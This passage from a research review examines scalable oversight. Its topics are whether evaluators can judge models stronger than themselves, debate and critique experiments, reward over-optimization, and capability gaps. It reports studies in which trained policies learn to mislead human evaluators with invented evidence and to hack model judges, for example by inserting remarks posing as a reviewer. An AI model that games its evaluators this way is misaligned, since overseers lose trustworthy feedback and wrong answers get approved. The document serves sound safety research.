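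The match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always know when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the others. On the timed stories, the same calculation predicts 72%, but the actual figure was 76.8%. People evidently did something more useful than copying there, most likely checking quotations.

If people add value through knowledge the model lacks, their contribution shrinks as models learn more, but it could last longer if they add value by catching unsupported claims.

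### When help misleads

Recchia and colleagues then designed two experiments in which people would have little knowledge of their own to add. The questions, each with two possible answers, came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on three of the four when asked directly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

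The average includes one question per participant that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered that question correctly. In 20 of these 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So people can sometimes catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. But an evaluator who picked the right answer only 37.5% of the time (q = 0.375 in the earlier selection model) would make the policy worse on those questions.

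Half of the participants had also read an argument for each answer before they began. Overall they did about as well as the others, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

The second experiment gave people much more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

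| Help | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its research suggestions, then online research | 73% |

Neither assisted group beat the 75% it would have scored by accepting every answer. Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and each one that a person verifies can make the conclusion seem more credible. Paying some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent this.

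The two best of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%, so the group is too small and varied to show that seeing the answers lowered scores. Experts thought only about 40% of the research suggestions would point a non-expert in a productive direction, so better suggestions might have worked.

Other research on people working with AI has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes it less likely that assistance will keep evaluators ahead, because they need it most when the AI is already better.

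### A weaker model in the person's place

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model as the non-expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this on a range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, comparing two kinds of assistance. In *debate*, two copies of a strong model argue in front of the judge. In *consultancy*, a single copy argues for one answer. The judges also answered the questions unaided for comparison.

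Model judges let researchers run thousands of trials, set the size of the capability gap and repeat the same case with different help. But a weak model may share the strong model's misconceptions, and it has less independent knowledge to contribute than a person does. These experiments also leave out people's experience, their knowledge of what they wanted, and the particular ways they get tired, defer to machines or persuade themselves. Models have biases too, including a form of confirmation bias, but researchers can't assume that the same remedies work for models and people.

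*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports the most direct measurement so far of how assisting a weaker judge affects its feedback. The stronger model, the policy, attempts a problem, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with hidden tests and answer keys for 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

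The judge sees the problem and the answer, with one of four amounts of help. In the first condition, it gets nothing more. In the second, it also reads the policy's defense of its answer, so the policy acts as a single adviser. In the third, it reads the opening statement of a critic, a second copy of the policy that is free to agree or disagree. In the fourth, a full debate, both copies argue for two rounds.

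The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and R is the share of answers of that kind that the judge correctly identifies. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. If the policy is right 74% of the time, that judge has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

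The fullest results are from tests in which Qwen3.5-35B judged the larger Qwen3.5-122B's answers to programming problems. The researchers also tried giving the judge simpler instructions, and using Qwen3.5-122B itself as the judge.

| What the judge sees | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler instructions | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Answer and the policy's defense | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
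| Answer and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The first row shows that the evaluator's advantage was negative before any help. Under the original instructions, the smaller judge scored 14 points lower than the policy, the larger model, when both graded the same answers. Under the simpler instructions, the larger model scored 0.788 and the smaller one was about 4 points behind. Much of the smaller judge's apparent weakness came from the original instructions, which told it to be suspicious and to build its own test of each answer, and it often got those tests wrong.

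The policy's defense helped the smaller judge by about 3 points. The critic's opening helped it by 10 to 19 points and brought it level with the larger judge. Further rounds of argument added nothing. The larger judge benefited less, gaining under 5 points from the critic.

Debate didn't help every pair of models. The table below gives the changes in macro-F1, in points, under the original instructions.

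| Policy and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding the critic's opening to the answer | Gain from full debate over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% and 65% | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 63% and 13% | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 61% and 29% | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% and 59% | −1.6 | +1.4 |
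| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% and 52% | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Elasky and colleagues found that in the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the model had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Because they had only five pairs, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis.

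Where debate worked, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Compared with a single adviser, debate cut the rate of these mistakes by 7 to 10 percentage points without making judges reject many more right answers. For training, preventing wrong approvals is more valuable than preventing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it.

These judges scored within 3 points of the critic. Since the critic was a copy of the policy, debate raised the judges to roughly the policy's level as a grader but not clearly above it, so they didn't regain an advantage in the strict sense. Relying on the critic's judgement is still useful for feedback, but only while the critic reports the flaws it finds. No one trained these critics to win or to please the judge, and the study didn't train a policy on the verdicts.

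### What defenders of debate reply

Defenders of debate can answer that Recchia and colleagues never tested it in full. They came closest when they showed people an argument for each answer, which seemed to help when the model was wrong. Earlier human experiments were more favorable to debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were significantly more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

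The choice of comparison explains some of this disagreement. In experiments like that one, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. In real use, a model usually argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any method beat a modern frontier model advising in that way. Elasky and colleagues did compare debate with that kind of adviser, and debate still won for three of five pairs, but their judges were models.

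Some defenders accept that consistent human error is a real weakness and want to design around it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes breaking a large judgement into a tree of smaller questions and consulting people only at the ends of the branches. Researchers could then choose when to ask people, how to train the judges and whether to let debaters raise counterarguments. The post also suggests that the procedure report uncertainty whenever a debate leads to questions unlike those that people normally answer well. UK AISI expects these changes to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

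Debate could fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw in it. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as a method of oversight, thinks experiments since the original debate paper have been too small or weak in various ways to detect such arguments, and he hopes for more trials with people. If he is right, debate could still fail in this way despite the encouraging results.

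### What help do graders actually get?

Elasky and colleagues cite two OpenAI studies, Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024), in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes invented problems too. Saunders et al. also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics, so the help may improve along with the model being checked.

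For work that no program can score, such as creative writing, developers rely heavily on human experts, models that grade answers, or both. Experts may also write the rubrics, the lists of criteria that a model uses for grading. Sandwiching, by contrast, brings in experts only at the end. A rubric lets a grader apply expert knowledge that it lacks, but only on subjects that someone has already mastered.

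These studies and practices show what kinds of help are possible, but not how much help graders had when training any particular assistant. When Tom Reed asked Irving for a rough guess at how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to keep superintelligent systems under control, Irving named character training, monitoring and "some version of scalable oversight", a general term for methods like debate and critique. His answer is about plans for future systems, so it doesn't tell us which tools graders use.

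If graders have effective help, the claim that evaluators out-judge the model is about the evaluator together with her tools, and an experiment with an unaided supervisor understates her advantage. In the Qwen experiment, the judge scored between 0.66 and 0.75 alone and 0.85 with a single critique.

The source of the help also affects which explanation of RLHF the results support. A search engine, a program that runs the code or an expert's rubric gives the evaluator information from outside the policy, which may let her judge better than the policy does. A critique from a copy of the policy mostly draws on the policy's existing ability to assess its own answers. Training on the resulting verdicts may work very well, but elicitation would explain that success as much as the evaluator's judgement would.

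## What happens when a model is optimized against an evaluator it can outdo?

The model usually improves at first. If training continues against the same evaluator, the model often stops improving or gets worse, while the evaluator's scores keep rising. Researchers have reproduced this over-optimization many times. They have much weaker evidence that it starts sooner when the model is more capable than its evaluator, as the out-judging explanation predicts.

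Most weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments could not have detected it, because their examples did not change in response to the supervisor's labels.

### How accuracy can fall when the evaluator stays the same

Suppose that at the start 60% of a policy's answers are right, 35% are obviously wrong and 5% are convincingly wrong. The evaluator picks a right answer over an obviously wrong one 95% of the time, but over a convincingly wrong one only 30% of the time. She picks a convincingly wrong answer over an obviously wrong one 95% of the time. In each round the policy writes pairs of answers, she picks one from each pair, and training makes the policy produce the three kinds of answer in the proportions she picked.

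| Rounds of training | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | q on the policy's current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 85.4% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.30 |

As before, q is how often she picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. Her judgement never changes, and on stored pairs from the original policy she would still score 0.87. But her choices remove only the mistakes she can spot. After two rounds q is below one half, so the third round makes the policy worse.

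An improving policy can also lower q. Its answers become closer in quality, and *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that reward models and model judges are less reliable on close comparisons. This does little harm if the answers are almost equally good.

In either case, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns, accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead.

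### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements. Paying people to grade answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as better. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

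They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no penalty for straying from the initial policy. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. They measured how far the answers had moved from the initial policy's as

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

With the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two simple formulas fitted the results:

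best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it decline earlier. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

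Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a larger policy over-optimizes more. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. If the gap between policy and evaluator drove the decline, the larger policy's gold score should have peaked earlier or fallen further below its proxy score. They found almost no difference in either. The larger policy gained less, but it started from a higher score. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which is larger than one policy and smaller than the other.

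This is evidence against a simple version of the out-judging explanation, in which only the size of the gap matters, because the quality of the proxy clearly mattered and the size of the policy hardly did. But the experiment tested only two policy sizes, which is too few to reveal a threshold. The gold model was also no larger than the bigger policy, and any answer it wrongly scored highly counted as good. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

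The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a more capable policy doesn't always overoptimize more.

### People judging answers that training has made more convincing

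*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's own judgement gets worse, using human evaluators before and after RLHF. Gao's gold model could not show this.

The first task used two-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset used in the first sandwiching experiment. The policy, Llama-2-7B, chose an answer and argued for it. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences between chatbots' answers.

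In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests, so training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. This reward agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

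The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, hired online, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
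|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers, although correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approve, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS, a relative increase of about 60% on each. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

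In the first version of the QuALITY task, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, worse than chance, after the model was trained. They were still trying, since the readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's arguments had become more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Training on true correctness instead improved the answers and misled people far less, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

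These evaluators were hampered by short time limits and missing information, not by a model far more capable than they were. A computer science student with enough time could have found many of the bugs, and a reader who finished the passage could have answered the question. The experiment therefore shows that training can exploit limited checking, but not how people's judgement changes as a model becomes more capable than they are.

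Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that the original paper's finding applies to ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that the QuALITY reward models were never given the passage. The policy received only its opening, which was too little to answer roughly 88% of the questions. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

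Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference version with the full passage, a newer Llama model, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to about 70% instead of staying flat. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not decline as it had originally, so the model or the prompts must also have mattered. They did not test people or repeat the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

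The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real evaluators often lack time to read long sources. That fairly describes some grading, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage too. The QuALITY results are best read as a warning about rewarding arguments that nobody has checked against the source. The programming result is more relevant to RLHF, because the students could run the programs and the policy usually had the whole problem.

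### Reinforcement learning against weaker and stronger judges

More recent experiments use a language model as the judge and mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers can check every verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation that worries people. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

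The policy kept improving for a while after it became better than the judge at solving the problems, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. A policy trained with correct answers instead of the judge reached 77.3%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. Partway through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or another reviewer. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

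When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the policy exploited it sooner. The policy also exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in ordinary RLHF, than when it graded one at a time. Training a critic alongside the policy kept the judge accurate for much longer.

But a judge can fail in this way without being less capable than the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), one copy of Qwen3-4B, the policy, answered grade-school mathematics problems while another judged the answers, and the policy then trained on those judgements. Instructions that discouraged reasoning kept the policy's accuracy at about 20%, whereas the judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself. Training still raised the share of answers the judge approved from 72% to 94%, without improving accuracy.

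Zhou also had other models judge the answers from before and after training, and reported how much more often each approved right answers than wrong ones. We can convert this figure to q. Suppose a judge approves right answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, independently. From a mixed pair it picks the answer it approves, and tosses a coin if it approves both or neither. Then

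q = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = ½ + (T − F)/2

| Judge | q before training | q after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which supplied the reward | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.69 | 0.58 |

These are only estimates, since verdicts on two answers to the same question are unlikely to be independent. But q fell for every judge, including larger ones from other model families that were not used in training. The largest judge kept the most accuracy.

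The judges could have judged more accurately. Qwen3-4B approved 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, and 72% when it was only told to recompute. A judge's ability can therefore matter less than whether the judge uses it. Reading a plausible solution seems to have made Qwen3-4B more likely to agree with it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of a judge's quality from the effect of its lead over the policy. The experiment trained two small policies on the same kind of mathematics, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. If the lead matters most, a judge with a larger lead should take at least as long to begin accepting many of its policy's new mistakes. One comparison, planned in advance, paired a 3-billion-parameter judge with a weak policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge with a stronger one.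 The smaller judge had the larger lead, but it began accepting a large share of new mistakes 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold.

Across the 12 combinations, a judge's initial ability to score right answers above wrong ones predicted how badly the policy eventually fooled it. The judge's lead over the policy was a weaker predictor, but Wang could not reliably separate the two explanations with so few combinations. The judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of them, and in the other it could solve about as many problems as the policy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a policy is well ahead of its judge.

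In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested wider gaps in that direction. They trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. They measured quality with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Larger training judges led to higher-scoring stories, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

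The effect of policy size depended on the type of judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher quality. With a judge of the same size that reasoned first, the largest policy's quality peaked after about 130 of 460 training steps, the second largest's after 320, and the two smallest policies' near the end. The reasoning judges had been more accurate than the verdict-only judges on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained against them were usually worse.

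These results depend on the 32-billion-parameter judge, which may itself have overrated the policies' outputs. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports policies that scored well with a gold judge by producing adversarial outputs, which also did well on a widely used benchmark.

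In other comparisons, larger policies did better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade medical answers from policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three exploited the grader, but the larger ones also scored higher with a separate panel of judges. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking was less common in larger models, although the best result for a 32-billion-parameter model was still a hacking rate of 11.9%.

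These findings are easier to reconcile if greater capability has two opposite effects. A more capable policy makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less for training to exploit, but the mistakes it still makes may be harder to spot. We can't predict which effect will be stronger from the size of the gap between policy and evaluator alone.

### Does stopping early solve the problem?

Developers rarely train until a model collapses. They stop after a limited number of steps and penalize the policy for moving too far, so over-optimization may have little effect on actual models. Some results support this. In the medical experiment, choosing the final version of each policy instead of the best one lowered the panel's score by at most 1.81%. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a small policy through 100 steps against a judge that estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The policy's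 average reward never exceeded its true accuracy.

But even short training can do damage. Zhou's policy was trained for only two rounds of at most 96 steps each, using DPO with its usual penalty. In Wang's experiments, which had no such penalty, the weakest judges were accepting a large share of new mistakes after about 13 steps. The safe number of steps may therefore differ greatly between judges.

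In Gao's experiments, the penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without it. Penalties can also prevent improvement. When Raychev and colleagues compared five penalty strengths, the weakest gave the highest quality and the strongest eliminated much of the possible gain. The best stopping point depends on true quality, which developers can't measure on tasks where they need the evaluator.

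Collecting fresh comparisons is a better defense, and many developers do it. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds give about 2.4 times (1 + log 4) the improvement of one round, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. In the experiments, a gold model defines what counts as good, so its labels are never wrong. Human judges can get worse as the answers change, and new comparisons would then repeat the judges' mistakes.

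Stopping early and collecting fresh comparisons probably explain part of RLHF's good record. Both are also compatible with evaluators whose advantage is shrinking, because a policy can keep improving until q reaches one half. Developers can't tell from good results up to that point how close they are to it.

### The missing measurement

The most direct test is to measure q on the policy's own answers before, during and after training, using the same evaluators for policies of several ability levels. Each study above did part of this. Zhou compared judges' accuracy before and after training, but mainly with one policy. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge throughout training, but their policies all started from the same model. Wang varied both the policy and the judge, but did little testing of policies more capable than their judges. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but only one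 size of model.

A fuller experiment could use problems whose answers the researchers know but the evaluators don't. At each stage, the policy would answer every problem twice, and evaluators who don't know the stage would compare the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. About 400 such pairs per stage would detect a fall in q from 0.7 to 0.6, a difference of three standard errors. At three minutes a pair, testing three policies at three stages each would take about 180 hours of evaluators' time, compared with 150 hours in Wen and colleagues' human study.

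The reward model and the policy should judge the same pairs as people do. If the reward model's accuracy falls but people's does not, new human comparisons should fix the problem. Comparing the policy's accuracy with the evaluators' would show whether they ever judged better than the policy and, if so, when they stopped. Training a second set of policies on correct answers would show how much harder the pairs become simply because the policy has improved.

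If q falls faster for more capable policies, and their accuracy stops rising as q nears one half, that would be strong evidence for the out-judging explanation. If accuracy keeps rising on problems where q is already at or below one half, that would favor elicitation.

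## Are the capability gaps that academics can afford large enough to show the advantage eroding?

The gaps are usually too small, and money is only part of the reason. Someone with a modest budget can now finetune an open model with 72 billion parameters, but many weak-to-strong experiments still pair models that score within a few percentage points of each other on the chosen task. When a supervisor is nearly as accurate as the student could become, its mistakes can't lower the student's accuracy much. Such an experiment can't show what happens when a model is much more capable than its evaluators.

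Researchers measure the capability gap by training compute, task accuracy or Elo rating. Two models can be far apart on one measure and close on another.

### How much compute separates the models?

Pretraining a model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. So if two models are trained on the same amount of text, the one with ten times as many parameters uses about ten times as much compute.

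Not every model family uses the same amount of training text for all its sizes. Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that all the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, whereas pretraining settings differ across the Qwen2.5 sizes. Except for OpenAI's figure, the gaps below assume equal amounts of text.

| Smallest and largest model | Study | Gap in compute (orders of magnitude) |
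|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family | Burns and colleagues | 7 |
| Pythia-14M and 2.8B | Canale | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 72B | Canale | 2.2 |
| OPT-125M and 13B | Tao and Li | 2.0 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | Afzali and colleagues | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3.1-8B | *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | 0.9 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B | Wen and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | 0.7 |

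Canale studied each size separately, so those two rows show the range within a model family rather than a supervisor paired with its student. The Qwen1.5 and Qwen3 models come from different generations, so the real gap between them is probably wider than 0.9.

No open model family comes close to OpenAI's range of seven orders of magnitude in training compute. If both models trained on the same amount of text, a gap that wide would require a student with ten million times as many parameters as its supervisor. Taking the two models from different families gets closer. A 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁴, a gap of 5.2 orders of magnitude.

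But a supervisor as weak as Pythia-14M may be useless. Canale excluded it from two of four simple classification tasks because its accuracy was below 90%. On a harder task it might do no better than chance, and its labels would then give the student no information about which answers are right.

Canale's experiments also show how little compute finetuning now takes. One set of 67 runs, covering seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, took 68 GPU-hours in total. The runs used QLoRA, which compresses a model's weights to four bits each, freezes them and trains a small add-on. Compressed this way, 72 billion weights take up 36 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics card. But these were short runs on two-choice questions. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute because the model has to write out many answers.

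Researchers with larger budgets can do more with the same models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had a dozen AI agents spend a week improving the training of GLM-4-32B, and another dozen do the same for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Most of the leading open models above 72B parameters are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total and active parameter counts can differ by a factor of ten or more, so comparing total counts can badly misjudge the gap in compute.

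### Accuracy and Elo

Compute has a more basic drawback for a question about RLHF, because human evaluators can't be measured in compute but can be scored on accuracy. The accuracy gap is the strong ceiling minus the supervisor's score on the same test, and it is also the denominator of the PGR.

The accuracy gap between two models doesn't always match how different they seem. In Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was 32 points ahead of its predecessor on logic puzzles, while Qwen3.5-122B was only nine points ahead of the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B on programming problems. A researcher who wants a wide gap may do better to change the task than to pay for a larger model.

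Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure the gap by how often one side beats the other. If the weaker side has rating E₁ and the stronger side E₂, the weaker side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

With a 400-point Elo gap, the weaker side wins one time in eleven. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so 400 Elo points equal a difference of about 2.3 in reward model score.

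Researchers often compare language models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. This lets them compare models whose size and training are secret. But the ratings depend on human judgement. If people could no longer tell which of two very capable models had answered better, the models' ratings would bunch together even as their abilities moved apart. Arena ratings are therefore least reliable where evaluators have lost their advantage.

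### A gap of a quarter of a point

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the May 2026 study of weak-to-strong reward models, shows that an accuracy gap can mean little. It took about 2,400 GPU-hours on A6000s, or 100 days on a single card. The researchers used three collections of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a weak supervisor and a strong student on each collection, then tested every student on new pairs from the same collection and on the other two collections of the same kind.

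These are some of the results on new pairs from the same collection, averaged over three training runs:

| Models and collection | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Accuracy gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 5.31 | 32% |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | 70.02% | 73.11% | 72.54% | 2.52 | 123% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 72.68% | 79.23% | 3.49 | −88% |
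| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 0.26 | 173% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | 0.08 | about 1,000% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen supervisor scored 71.05%, the student 71.50% and the ceiling 71.31%, so the student's PGR is 0.45/0.26, or 173%. The three scores are nearly the same, and dividing by a gap close to zero turns noise into a large percentage, so this PGR doesn't show that weak labels worked far better than correct ones. The researchers warn that the PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small, and they also report raw differences in accuracy.

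How many test pairs would it take to establish a gap of 0.26 points? Suppose two judges disagree on a share d of the pairs. On each of those, exactly one of them is right. Score the pair +1 if that is the first judge and −1 if it is the second, and score every other pair 0. The average score is the difference in accuracy, δ, and over n pairs its standard error is about √(d/n). For δ to equal two standard errors,

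n = 4d/δ²

If the judges disagree on 15% of pairs, a gap of 0.0026 would equal two standard errors with 4 × 0.15 / 0.0026², or about 89,000 pairs. The test set had 2,332. Even with 89,000 pairs, the measured gap would fall below two standard errors about half the time if the real gap were this size. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 174,000 pairs.

Retraining adds more noise. Over the three runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points for the supervisor and 0.72 for the ceiling model. This variation alone gives the 0.26-point gap a standard error of about 0.56 points.

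The Llama models did better on HelpSteer3, where the ceiling beat the supervisor by 5.31 points. With the same 15% disagreement, about 210 pairs are enough to establish a gap that size, and the test set had 915. The student's lead over its supervisor is less certain, because it was only 1.71 points and would take about 2,050 pairs to establish. With 915 pairs, the margin of error at two standard errors is about 2.6 points. Even if we treat the 5.31-point gap as exact, the PGR could be anywhere from about −16% to 80%, so the student may have learned nothing beyond its supervisor or may have nearly reached the ceiling.

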